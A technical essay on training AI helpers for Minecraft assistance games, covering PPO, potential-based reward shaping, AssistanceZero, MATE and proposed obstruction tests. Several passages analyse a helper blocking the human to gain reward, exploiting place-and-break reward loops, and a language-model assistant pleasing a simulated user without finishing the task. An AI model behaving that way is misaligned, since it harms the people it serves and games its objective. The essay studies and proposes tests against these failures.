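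The study's design would work quite well for testing a PPO helper. Each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then once in each condition. Laidlaw and colleagues balanced the order of conditions across participants to cancel out the effect of learning the house, and they compared each person's action count with that person's count when building alone. They also asked whether people wanted the helper to be less active in placing and breaking blocks, which is a simple check on whether it got in the way. Detecting a saving as small as the 4.5% seen in simulation would probably take more than sixteen participants.

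### Testing for obstruction

Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the own-action reward could encourage obstruction, but they report no test for it. Most of the tools for such a test already exist, because the released code has separate commands for running the human model with and without a helper.

To measure how the helper affects the human's speed, researchers should compare the human model's progress throughout the episode, as well as its final return, with and without the helper. Both conditions should use the same houses and starting positions, because some houses are much harder than others. When it works alone, the imitation model completes 9% of a house after three minutes, 17% after five, 41% after ten and 71% after twenty. With a helper that builds early and obstructs late, progress would start above this curve and then flatten out, which the final score alone could hide. The comparison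 should also include an inert helper, to separate the effect of the helper's actions from the effect of its taking up space.

**Blocked paths.** A better measure of blocking than the human's failed moves is the length of its shortest route to a position where it can work on an unfinished part of the house. This length can be calculated at every step, with the helper and its incorrect blocks in place and again with them removed, which takes very little computation on a grid of 1,100 locations. If the route is often much longer with the helper there, or doesn't exist, the helper is blocking the human, whether or not it learned to do so for the reward. Counting failed moves may not work in this simulator because invalid actions have zero probability. The human model would rarely, if ever, try to walk into a helper standing in a doorway, so the count would stay near zero.

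Ordinary test episodes may contain few chances for a helper to gain reward by obstructing the human, so researchers could create some. They could start episodes with ten blocks left to place and the human inside a room with one exit, train helpers that can see the goal, and compare how often the helpers block the exit under the own-action reward and under the shared reward. If even these helpers never block it, that is fairly good evidence that PPO doesn't find the strategy easily.

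A helper may place blocks that the human was about to place. We can measure this by returning to the state just before each correct block the helper places, running the human model forward without the helper, and counting the steps until the human places that block. If the count is typically one or two, the helper is mostly taking the human's next block, and its share of the house overstates its value. This side effect is milder than obstruction and probably more common.

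The same tests should include helpers trained on the shared reward, because sharing the human's reward doesn't rule out all interference. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when the human also has an incomplete view of the world, an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human can observe, even if the human plays optimally. The simulated human in Minecraft sees the whole grid, but a real player sees only what is on the screen, and a badly placed wall can hide much of the house.

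### Changing the human model

All the PPO results come from testing helpers with the one human model they trained with, so a helper may have learned that model's habits rather than how to help people in general. Laidlaw and colleagues tested AssistanceZero helpers with human models not used in training, and the results show how much this can matter.

They trained one helper with each of eight human models and tested every pairing for 100 episodes. One of the human models, the fast builder trained by PPO, which could see the goal, took 389 actions to finish a house alone. It took between 401 and 537 with any of the eight helpers, and the houses were no more complete. The helper trained with the imitation model reduced that model's count from 200 actions to 166, but it raised the fast builder's to 529.

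Some of the extra actions may be the fast builder's own clumsy response to having a partner, since it learned to build alone and doesn't behave much like a person. It also knows where every block goes and works quickly, so a helper has little useful work to do but can still make mistakes. Still, a helper can add to a fast partner's work even if it clearly saves work for a slow one.

A good next test for the PPO helpers would pair them with the human model that combines imitation with planning. That model completes 91% of a house in 20 minutes, close to the 95% that real participants complete. Nearly half of the best PPO helper's 7.2 points come from parts of the house that the imitation model would have left unfinished, and a partner that finishes almost everything would leave far fewer of them.

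## What the theory of reward shaping says about the limits

The best PPO helper owed part of its 7.2% to a reward that its designers didn't want it to maximize. Changing the reward can be harmless if the best policy stays the same. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out when this happens in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999). Their theorem also helps explain why shaping helped so little in Minecraft.

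### The theorem

Give every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. At each step, add the discounted change in that score to the reward:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding this term leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever the scores are. They also proved that if an added term does not have this form, there is some environment in which it changes which policy is best.

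To see why the potential term is safe, add it up over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_1)$$

The score of each state between the first and last is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so it cancels. If the scores are bounded, the last state's term shrinks towards zero as the episode gets longer. That leaves $-\Phi(s_1)$, which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

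*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) proves the converse with a three-state counterexample. An agent can go straight from the first state to the last, or take a detour through the second. Suppose the added rewards total 0 on the direct route and 1 on the detour. A potential term couldn't produce this difference, because both routes start and finish in the same states and the final state has a score of zero. Suppose also that the task's own reward is 0.5 for the direct route and 0 for the detour. The direct route is better for the task, but an agent trained with the added rewards will take the detour, because its total reward is 1 rather than 0.5.

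The converse shows only that some such environment exists. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that people sometimes read the converse as ruling out every other kind of shaping. Other forms can be safe when you know more about the environment or the added term, but they need a separate argument.

A potential-based bonus gives the helper credit early, then cancels it through lower rewards later. Consider the half-point bonus for correct blocks, which a helper could collect repeatedly by breaking and replacing the same block. To turn it into a potential term, let $\Phi$ be minus half the number of blocks still missing. With $\gamma=0.95$, placing a correct block then adds 0.475 more than waiting does. But with one block fewer missing, every later step adds 0.025 less than it would have, and the discounted total of those reductions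 is $0.025\times19=0.475$. The ordinary bonus lowered the confidence at which guessing becomes worthwhile from 50% to 40%, whereas the potential-based version leaves it at 50%.

### Endings, partners and hidden goals

If an episode has a definite end, the last state's term may not vanish, and the agent could earn extra reward by finishing in a state with a high score. The usual remedy is to set $\Phi$ to zero wherever an episode can end. Bahrpeyma cites a 2017 paper by Grześ showing that a learner can settle on a different policy if this condition fails. In Minecraft, a score based on missing blocks is already zero for a finished house, but if an episode runs out of time with the house unfinished, the designers would have to set the score to zero themselves. This correction hardly matters at the start of the episode, because $0.95^{1500}$ is practically zero, but it matters over the last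 few dozen steps.

When several players learn at once, each player's best policy depends on what the others do. The theorem then applies to Nash equilibria, sets of policies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Lu and colleagues proved both directions for general-sum stochastic games, in which the players act in one shared world but each may have its own reward. Each player $i$ gets its own potential:

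$$F_i(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi_i(s')-\Phi_i(s)$$

with $\Phi_i=0$ in every terminal state. The proof subtracts $\Phi_i(s)$ from the value that player $i$ can expect from each combination of actions in state $s$. This lowers all the values equally, so no player gains a new reason to change its policy. The lowered values turn out to be exactly those of the shaped game, so the two games have the same equilibria.

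Designers can therefore shape the helper's reward alone, even if the human model is learning too. But a game can have several equilibria, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the players will reach. With a fixed human model, as in the PPO experiments, the single-agent theorem is enough.

The training program knows the goal $\theta$, although the helper doesn't, and the score can use that knowledge. The goal stays the same throughout an episode, so the scores still cancel and leave $-\Phi(s_1,\theta)$. The helper chooses neither the starting state nor the house. Averaged over all houses, its return therefore shifts by

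$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(s_1,\theta)\right]$$

whatever its policy. This argument makes no assumption about what the helper can see or remember. The policy doesn't take the reward as an input either, so the helper can't read the goal off the score, and it can do without the score after training.

*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the score can also depend on the history of states. Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 result by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko that lets the score change during training, as long as the training program subtracts the same score when the agent leaves a state as it added when the agent arrived. A designer could therefore base the score on a goal predictor that is still learning. If the algorithm reuses stored experience, though, updating only one of the two scores in a stored step would stop the scores from cancelling.

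### The Minecraft reward is already shaped

In a building game, the obvious score is minus the number of edits left, $\Phi(s,\theta)=-d(s,\theta)$. Its potential term at a discount of 0.95 is $d(s,\theta)-0.95\,d(s',\theta)$. The Minecraft reward is $d(s,\theta)-d(s',\theta)$, which is almost the same. Writing one in terms of the other gives

$$R=-0.05\,d(s',\theta)+\left[0.95\,\Phi(s',\theta)-\Phi(s,\theta)\right]$$

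The Minecraft reward is therefore a charge of 0.05 per step for each remaining edit, plus a potential term. By the theorem, it ranks policies exactly as the charge alone would. (When time runs out on an unfinished house, the match is exact only if the charge for the missing work continues forever.)

The charge on its own would be hard to learn from. Finishing an edit $k$ steps sooner would show up only as slightly lower charges spread over those steps, with a total of

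$$0.05\,(1+0.95+\dots+0.95^{k-1})=1-0.95^k$$

This equals the earlier estimate of what a correct block adds to the shared return. The potential term immediately adds a full point for the block to the helper's reward and subtracts the excess later. Designers usually add shaping to get immediate feedback like this, which the Minecraft reward already provides.

Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 analysis by Laud and DeJong, which explains that shaping helps by reducing the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. The helper already gets that reward as soon as it places a block, so shaping can't shorten the delay. A further potential could reward the helper for walking towards unfinished parts of the house, which might speed up training a little, but the helper still wouldn't know which blocks are correct, which is the main difficulty.

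Changing the Minecraft reward to the exact potential form would be a mistake, because the whole incentive to build comes from the small difference between the two formulas. With the exact form, the return would be $d(s_1,\theta)$ for every policy, apart from a negligible remainder. A helper standing idle beside a house that needs 200 more edits would earn 10 points per step, and nothing it did would change its total.

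### Why place-and-break loops persist

Some of the baseline helpers kept placing and breaking the same block. Breaking a correct block and putting it back earns −1 and then a discounted +0.95, for a loss of 0.05, which is one step's penalty for one extra edit. In the earlier example, PPO needed about 41 visits to a situation to detect a gain of 0.40 through the noise of the human's rewards. By the same standard, detecting a loss of 0.05 takes about 2,600 visits.

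If the block is missing at the start, the loop is slightly better than waiting, because placing the block and then breaking it earns $1-0.95=0.05$. Repeating this forever earns about 0.51, compared with 1 for placing the block and leaving it there. The loop is never the best policy, but it is much better than guesses that lose 0.8 on average.

A potential term cannot lower the loop's return relative to waiting, because it adds the same amount to two steps of looping as to two steps of waiting. The loop also loses 0.05 per cycle under the own-action reward, but that reward makes the alternatives more attractive because a correct block elsewhere always earns the full point. With a discount factor closer to 1, the loop would lose even less. The designers could penalize the helper for breaking a block it has just placed, but this would also discourage it from correcting its mistakes.

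The theory also gives a test for the unclear case in the Minecraft reward, a block of the wrong type in a place that needs some block. Ignoring discounting, a reward that is just a change in score must add up to zero around any closed loop. If placing the wrong block earns 0, breaking it must also earn 0. The score would then be minus the number of locations that don't match the house, which is a valid potential. If breaking the block earns +1 instead, no score fits the reward, and the agent can keep gaining reward by placing and breaking the wrong block.

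### A potential works like a baseline

The potential term also can't remove the noise that comes from the human's later actions. From step $t$ onward, the scores cancel in the same way as before, so the shaped return is

$$G'_t=G_t-\Phi(s_t)$$

The shift is fixed once the agent reaches $s_t$, so $G'_t$ varies exactly as much as $G_t$, whatever the human does afterwards. In the earlier example, the human's rewards gave the return a standard deviation of 1.28, and it would still be 1.28 with any potential.

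PPO already subtracts a baseline, the value function's prediction $V$. After shaping, a fully trained value function predicts $V-\Phi$, and the advantage becomes

$$(G_t-\Phi)-(V-\Phi)=G_t-V$$

The potential cancels out, as it also does with the mixture of predictions and observed rewards that PPO uses in practice. A potential therefore affects PPO's updates only while the value function is inaccurate. At best, it starts the value function closer to the correct values. With a perfect value function, the 41 visits would fall to about 22, and a perfect potential could not reduce them further.

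Wiewiora (2003) proved an exact version of this for tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the return expected from each action in each state. As Bahrpeyma explains, a learner that gets the potential term and starts with zeros in its table behaves like an unshaped learner whose table starts at $\Phi(s)$, provided both choose actions using only the differences between the values in a state. The equivalence doesn't carry over exactly to neural networks, where details irrelevant in theory can matter. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko (2025) in which adding a constant to every score made the shaping work better.

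A potential that uses the hidden goal can add noise. In *PhysEDA* (2026), a learning method for electronic design, every episode starts from an empty layout, so the starting potential is a constant for each design and the baseline absorbs it. The Minecraft helper's value function can't fully absorb a potential based on the goal, because the goal isn't one of its inputs. Suppose $\Phi=-0.1\,d$, where $d$ is the number of edits left, and that, given the history, the house is equally likely to need 150 or 250 more edits. The potential raises the full return by 15 points in one case and 25 in the other, while the value function can only predict 20. The resulting error of 5 points either way is about four times as large as the noise from the human, though it doesn't favour any action on average.

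The theorem therefore gives no guarantee about speed. A poor choice of $\Phi$ can slow learning without limit, as *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns, and in extreme cases steer exploration away from the useful parts of the environment. Lu and colleagues repeat the advice of Ng, Harada and Russell to choose a $\Phi$ close to the best return achievable from each state. If the match were perfect, an agent could act optimally by looking only at its next reward. But calculating this $\Phi$ would require solving most of the problem first.

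### The own-action reward falls outside the theorem

Training on the own-action reward amounts to adding $-R^H$ to the shared reward. The total of this term over an episode depends on what the helper does, because the helper affects what the human earns, whereas the total of a potential term would not. In the ten-block example, the human earned 4.52 when the players cooperated and nothing when the helper shut the human out. No choice of $\Phi$ can reproduce that difference, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

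Basing the score on the history does not get around this. Suppose the score is minus everything the human has contributed so far. Without discounting, its change at each step is exactly $-R^H$. But the score has to return to zero at the end of the episode, and that final change would add back the human's whole contribution. The helper would be training on the shared reward again, with the human's part arriving all at once at the end, which would make learning harder.

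Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed a method for turning any reward into a potential term by letting the score, $\Phi(s,a)$, depend on the action as well as the state. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can change the best policy. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that when the score depends on the action, the agent has to add it back to its estimated values before choosing an action. Standard PPO has no such step because it doesn't choose actions by comparing estimated values.

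Behboudian and colleagues suggested shrinking the extra reward to zero by the end of training, so that the final objective is the original one, whatever form the extra reward took. The same reasoning supports a gradual return from the own-action reward to the shared reward, although PPO still has to correct any bad behavior the agent has learned in the training time that remains.

Idleness penalties and ordinary bonuses also fall outside the theorem, because their totals depend on how often the helper waits or places a block. The theorem doesn't apply to the block-placing loss either, because that loss doesn't change the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues reduced the loss's weight from 1 to 0 over the first two million of about 4.9 million training steps. After that, it could no longer push the helper towards behaviour that earned less reward.

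### Using potentials to assign credit

Potential terms can include information about what each agent contributed. Bahrpeyma credits Devlin and colleagues (2014) with combining potential terms and difference rewards. If you simply add a potential term to a difference reward, the sum ranks an agent's policies the same way the difference reward alone does, so it keeps any guarantee the difference reward had.

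The default action used in a difference reward can also define the potential. For a helper with a fixed human model, let $\Phi(s,\theta)$ be the return the human model would earn if the helper did nothing from then on. In the earlier example, the human would have placed a block ten steps later. If the helper places it now, it gets 1 point from the shared reward and loses 0.60 through the drop in potential, so it immediately receives the 0.40 that placing the block early is worth. Waiting earns 0 on average. If the helper obstructs a doorway, the potential and the helper's reward both fall at once.

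Estimating this potential would require a second network or many simulated runs. Errors in the estimate could slow learning but couldn't change the best policy, as long as the scores cancel properly. This is an advantage over subtracting an estimated difference directly. However, the full return would be as noisy as before. PPO would benefit only insofar as it relies on rewards soon after each action and uses the potential to summarize later ones.

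Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MARS-RA*, tested a potential based on judgments of each agent's contribution. They trained teams of two to four simulated robots to pass through a narrow doorway, herd sheep into another room or collect balls. A team received +1 for completing the task and −1 for a collision or for running out of time, with up to 2,000 steps per episode. The method works as follows:

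1. A large multimodal model, which can interpret both images and text, looks at the camera views of two robots and judges which one is contributing more. It judges each pair in both orders to reduce any bias towards the first or second image.
2. A Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise comparisons into ratings, gives each robot a score that best fits all the judgments.
3. The scores are rescaled so that they are positive and add up to 1 across the team. Each robot's share is its potential, with zero at the end of the episode.
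4. The robots train with MAPPO on the team's reward plus a weight $\rho$ times the potential term.

After 50 million steps, the success rates were:

| Weight $\rho$ | Doorway | Sheep | Balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | 2% | 6% | 3% |
| 0.03 | 35% | 52% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 66% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 66% | 47% |
| 1 | 52% | 68% | 46% |
| 5 | 40% | 51% | 39% |

In theory, the weight on the shaping term doesn't change which policies are best, but it strongly affected what the robots learned in the time available. A weight of 5 gave worse results than a weight of 1, so a term that leaves the best policies unchanged can still hinder training.

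The judgments didn't have to be very accurate. Wang and colleagues compared them with a detailed reward that measured each robot's progress, and those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model used in the main experiments, matched it about 70% of the time. Training with the judgments took up to 30 hours, compared with up to 16 for MAPPO alone. The researchers also trained two robots in a simulated copy of a real room, then ran them in the room itself. The robots got through the doorway without colliding in 16 of 25 attempts.

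A Minecraft helper is unlikely to gain as much as the robots did. The robots had almost no feedback until the end of an episode, while the helper gets feedback on every block. The helper also has to infer a hidden goal, which the robots did not. A judge given the blueprint could score the helper's contribution, but the helper would still have to work out what the house looks like.

The potential form matters a great deal for a score like this one, because a robot's share rises when its teammates seem to contribute less. If Wang and colleagues had given each robot its share as an ordinary bonus at every step, a robot could have gained by getting in its teammates' way. The potential form cancels any such gain by the end of the episode.

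### What safe shaping cannot change

Safe shaping can't make up for a helper's poor guesses. If the guesses are right only 40% of the time and the helper has no way to improve them, building lowers the shared return and waiting is the better policy. A potential term preserves that ranking, so it can make the helper build only by slowing its learning. It can help if the helper can make good predictions but hasn't yet learned that acting on them raises the shared return.

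Stronger measures, such as the own-action reward or a bonus for correct blocks, can get a poorly informed helper to build because they change which policy is best. They therefore need a separate justification. Designers could justify them by expecting practice to improve the helper's predictions and removing the extra incentive before training ends. Or they could compare results on the original objective with and without the helper. Such a comparison gives some support for the 7.2% helper, but only as a weak helper with little to gain from getting in the human's way.

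## Reducing the noise while keeping the shared reward

The own-action reward makes learning easier by leaving out the human's rewards, but the helper is supposed to improve those rewards too. Better baselines, planning, and controllers trained on the true reward all reduce the noise while keeping the original objective. A more radical approach drops the goal from the reward and instead rewards the helper for increasing the human's influence over what happens.

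### A value function that can see the goal

PPO's value function normally predicts the return from the history alone. But PPO uses the value function only during training, when the simulator has the blueprint of the house the human wants, so designers can give the value function that blueprint as an extra input. The policy still has to work without it. This arrangement is called an asymmetric actor-critic, because the critic (the value function) has more information than the actor (the policy).

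The extra input doesn't change the expected update. The helper chooses its action from the history $h$ without seeing $\theta$, so for any given history and goal, the prediction $V(h,\theta)$ is the same whichever action it chooses. Subtracting the prediction therefore has no effect on average, for the same reason that the human's unrelated rewards have none. But it does affect the noise. For a given history, the variance of the return splits into two terms:

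$$\operatorname{Var}(G\mid h)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\operatorname{Var}(G\mid h,\theta)\right]+\operatorname{Var}_\theta\left(\mathbb{E}[G\mid h,\theta]\right)$$

The last term is how much the average return varies across possible houses. An accurate goal-informed value function removes this term, but an ordinary one can't.

Suppose the human has just finished four walls. If the house needs a large roof, the human will earn a point on 30% of the coming steps, and if it needs only a few details, on 10%. The average returns are 6 and 2. An ordinary value function can only predict 4, so the total variance is about 5.5, of which 4 comes from not knowing which house the human is building. By the standard used earlier, PPO would need about 138 visits to detect a gain of 0.40, but only about 38 with a goal-informed value function. If the two rates were 22% and 18%, the variance would fall by only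 9%, so the benefit depends on how much knowing the goal helps predict future rewards.

The guarantee is exact if PPO uses full observed returns. In practice, PPO replaces some later rewards with the value function's predictions, so errors in those predictions can bias the update. The value function should therefore receive the history as well as the goal, because a helper with memory that has watched the human for ten minutes will do better than one that has just arrived, even if the world looks the same.

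A goal-informed value function doesn't give the helper information about which blocks are correct. If guesses are right 60% of the time, each one still earns +1 or −1, and PPO still has to average over many of them. Early in training, when the average guess loses points, PPO would also detect that loss sooner, so a better baseline on its own might make the helper inactive faster.

Laidlaw and colleagues do not report testing a goal-informed value function. Some of their 21 PPO variants are trained without a value-function loss, but none gives the value function the house as input. Their policy and value outputs share most of one network, so the value function would need its own network to keep the goal from leaking into the policy. This fairly small change would be one of the first things to try.

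### Counterfactual baselines

Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients (COMA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a baseline designed for teams. A central critic learns $Q$, the return to expect from each combination of the players' actions. Adapted to a helper and one human, each action's advantage is

$$A=Q(s,a^H,a^R)-\sum_a\pi(a\mid h)\,Q(s,a^H,a)$$

The second term averages over every action the helper could have taken, with the human's action held fixed. It plays the same role as the default action in a difference reward, but doesn't require choosing a default or running extra simulations.

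Subtracting this average leaves the expected update unchanged, because the average doesn't depend on the action the helper took. In general, a baseline can use anything that the helper's current action can't affect. That includes the human's action in the same step, since both players choose at once, but not the human's later actions, which the helper's block may have changed.

That limits how much noise a baseline can remove. In the earlier example, the human's reward in the current step contributes 0.16 of the total variance of 1.64, or about 10%, and later steps contribute the rest. COMA also averages out the later noise by replacing the observed return with the critic's estimate, but errors in the critic can then bias the update.

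Learning $Q$ is also hard in Minecraft because the helper has thousands of possible actions and rarely tries most of them. The simulator has access to the goal, so it could calculate the exact immediate reward for every available action. The critic would then only have to learn each action's effect on later rewards.

### Letting the true reward choose between policies

Yang, Meyer and de Nijs (2025), in *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias*, propose a way to use an imperfect reward without making it the final objective. Their method, Multi-agent Task Ensemble (MATE), trains several policies for each agent:

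- one policy for each "assistance reward", an extra reward that is easier to learn from but may favour the wrong behaviour;
- one policy for the true reward;
- a controller that looks at the current situation and picks which of the other policies will choose the next action.

The controller trains only on the true reward. All the policies learn from the experience that any of them produces, so a policy that rarely earns the true reward can learn from the others' successes.

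Yang, Meyer and de Nijs state that MATE with tabular Q-learning converges to the optimal policy even if the assistance rewards are poor, because the policy for the true reward is always among the candidates. This result doesn't cover neural networks. PPO normally learns only from its current policy's actions, so the PPO version of MATE needs a correction for experience that other policies collected.

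One test of MATE used a StarCraft map with three marines. The true reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and the assistance reward counted only damage to the enemy. An agent that pursues only damage doesn't protect itself, and agents trained on the assistance reward alone won about half their battles. Agents trained on a sum of the two rewards did about as well. Agents trained on the true reward alone received it too rarely to learn a good policy. Agents trained with MATE won nearly 100% of their battles, as did those trained with IRAT, an earlier method that trains two policies per agent and limits how far they can differ.

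Yang, Meyer and de Nijs found that switching one of the comparison methods from the assistance reward to the true reward halfway through training could destabilize learning. A gradual return from the own-action reward to the shared reward is less abrupt, but their result is still a reason to watch for a drop in performance during the change.

In Minecraft, the own-action reward could serve as the assistance reward and the shared reward as the true one. The controller would then choose between a few policies, which is much simpler than PPO's choice between thousands of actions, but it would still have to learn from the noisy shared return. It also couldn't correct bad behavior within a policy, only learn when to avoid using that policy. If every policy guessed badly, the best controller would pick whichever one built least. StarCraft has no hidden house to infer, so the experiment doesn't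 show whether MATE would help with that harder part of the problem.

### How AssistanceZero predicts and plans

Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained goal prediction separately from action. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends the search algorithm AlphaZero. Searching requires predicting the outcome and reward of each move. For a helper, the outcome depends on what the human does next and the reward depends on the hidden goal, so AssistanceZero learns to predict the human's actions and the goal.

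It uses one recurrent network with four outputs, or heads:

- The **policy head** suggests actions for the helper.
- The **value head** predicts the shared return.
- The **goal-prediction head** gives the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house.
- The **human-action head** gives the probability of each action the human might take next.

The goal-prediction head makes a problem with $10^{400}$ possible goals manageable. The reward for placing a block depends only on what belongs at that location, so the search can use ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 in total. If the head gives a block a 60% chance of being correct, and the reward is +1 for a correct block and −1 for a mistake, the search computes the expected reward for placing it as $2\times0.6-1=0.2$. PPO would have to estimate that average from many rewards of +1 and −1.

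To choose an action, AssistanceZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible futures one branch at a time:

1. Start at the current history and pick the helper action with the highest score,
$$Q(h,a)+c\,\pi(a\mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a)}$$
Here $Q$ is the average result of the action so far, $N$ is how often the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant, set to 1. The second part favours actions that the policy head recommends but the search has seldom tried.
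2. Draw a human action from the human-action head, work out the next state from the rules of the game, and estimate the reward from the goal predictions.
3. Repeat until the search reaches a history it hasn't visited before, then run the network there to get new predictions and a value.
4. Pass that value and the rewards along the way back up the branch, and update the averages.

During training, the search does this 100 times for every real step. Because 100 attempts can cover only a small fraction of the more than 20,000 possible actions, the search first chooses a kind of action, such as placing a block, and then a location and block type. The helper then picks an action at random, weighted strongly toward those the search tried most.

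Each head has its own training signal. The loss adds up five terms:

| Term | What it does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Moves the policy head towards the search's choices | 1 |
| Value | Reduces the squared error in predicting the observed shared return | 0.01 |
| Goal prediction | Makes the true house more probable | 3 |
| Goal stability | Keeps goal predictions close to those made when the data was collected | 0, rising to 30 |
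| Human action | Makes the human's actual action more probable | 1 |

The stability term was added because the goal predictions tended to overfit to the most recently seen houses. An episode can last 1,500 steps, and each training round adds only 64 of them, so the same houses can stay in use for more than twenty rounds. In a test on AssistanceZero, removing this term lowered the helper's share from 25.2% to 18.1%, but both figures have margins of about five points.

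In this design, unlike in PPO, a helper that stops building keeps learning about the goal. The goal-prediction head learns from every step because the human keeps building and the training program supplies the correct house. Once the predictions are good enough, the search finds placements worth making, and the policy head learns to copy them.

### Using the reward split without dropping the human's part

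The search has its own source of noise, because it draws the human's actions at random. AssistanceZero reduces this noise by treating the two parts of the reward differently:

$$\hat R=\sum_\theta R^H(s,a^H;\theta)\,\hat p(\theta\mid h')+\sum_\theta R^R(s,a^R;\theta)\,\hat p(\theta\mid h)$$

It estimates the human's part with the goal predictions from after the step, $h'$, and the helper's part with those from before it, $h$.

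The two-shape example shows why. The helper starts with even odds on the two shapes, and the human places the next block on top 80% of the time for the first shape and 20% for the second. Using predictions from before the step, the search assigns a value of 0 to a helper block that is correct only for the first shape. Using predictions from after the step, it would assign 0.6 if the simulated human built on top and −0.6 if the human built at the side. The average would still be 0, but each simulation would add an error of 0.6 for no benefit.

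The human's part of the reward should be calculated from the later predictions because the human knows the goal. Suppose placing a block on top is correct only for the first shape. After the human places one there, the first shape has an 80% chance of being the goal, so the human's reward averages 0.6. Using the earlier predictions would give an average of 0, which undervalues the human's work.

The two ways of estimating the helper's part agree on average because the helper can't see the goal, so its choice of action adds no information about the goal. The agreement is exact only if the network updates its predictions correctly. The own-action reward uses the same split but discards the human's part. AssistanceZero keeps that part, so a plan that gets in the human's way loses value if the human-action and value heads predict the effect. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report how much this reward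 estimate contributes to the result.

### Results with simulated and real people

AssistanceZero did far better than PPO with the same imitation-based human model. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained and tested a helper with a stronger human model, which combines imitation with planning:

| Human model | Helper | House completed | Human actions | Built by helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
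| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero, no search at test time | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

With the imitation model, 9 of the helper's 27 points made the house more complete, and the other 18 replaced work that the human model would have done. At 2.8 actions per point, those 18 points should have saved about 51 actions. The helper saved only 42, so the human model may have used some actions to correct mistakes. The stronger model leaves much less of the house unfinished, yet the helper saved it 66 actions, about as many as expected from the helper's share of the building.

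At test time, AssistanceZero's policy head alone does as well as the full search, so the benefit of search comes from training, where it gives the policy head better examples to learn from. Memory also matters a great deal, since the helper's share fell to −0.6% without it.

The helper also worked with people. Sixteen study participants, who didn't know which helper they were playing with, rated the AssistanceZero helper's usefulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the helper trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. They used significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone, and in several comments they praised how it learned from corrections. The sample is small, but the gap between 3.1 and 1.7 is well outside the margins of 0.4 and 0.3.

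It's less clear why AssistanceZero beats PPO. AssistanceZero trained for 500 rounds instead of 300, or about 8.2 million steps instead of 4.9 million. At 100 simulations per step, its search added roughly 800 million simulated steps. It also reused old experience, had a higher learning rate, and learned from the true house at every step. Adding a goal-prediction loss to PPO didn't help, so goal labels alone are not enough. The search, the extra training and the use of predicted rewards remain possible explanations.

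A small experiment would help separate these causes. Designers could train PPO as usual but replace the +1 or −1 for each placement with the average reward that a goal predictor expects, as the search does. If the predictions are accurate, this leaves the expected update unchanged, because the helper can't see the goal, and it removes the noise that comes from whether each guess happens to be right. For a block that is right 60% of the time, that noise has a variance of 0.96. If such a helper built nearly as much as AssistanceZero, designers could do without the search. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report trying this.

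### Larger assistance games and language models

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a performance guarantee for a repeated assistance game. Over $T$ rounds, the human and assistant together earn at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the reward that the best possible pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. The shortfall per round shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds. The paper also proves that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction.

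This guarantee isn't much use for building houses. The algorithms' running time grows with the number of hidden states, and $10^{400}$ possible houses is far too many. The algorithms also prescribe how the human should learn, but a Minecraft helper has to work with people as they are.

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to apply assistance games to language models. The human and the assistant would exchange messages, and each message would count as an action. The hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the human, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For coding, the goal could be a set of tests that the finished program must pass. A single reward at the end of a conversation would make credit assignment harder than in Minecraft, where every block earns a reward.

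Researchers have since built parts of such a system. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (2025) describes GOOD, a method that keeps a ranked set of possible goals in ordinary language and updates it from the conversation. GOOD serves the same purpose as the goal-prediction head but doesn't need a fixed list of goals. In simulated grocery shopping and household robotics, it chose better actions than systems that simply received the whole conversation.

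*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a small language-model assistant trained on conversations with simulated users that assess each reply as they go. Assistants that learned from these assessments outperformed those that learned from an external judge and took much less computation to train. Such frequent feedback should make credit assignment easier, but an assistant could learn to please the simulated user without completing the task. Partly to avoid this, Laidlaw and colleagues propose a judge with knowledge of the task.

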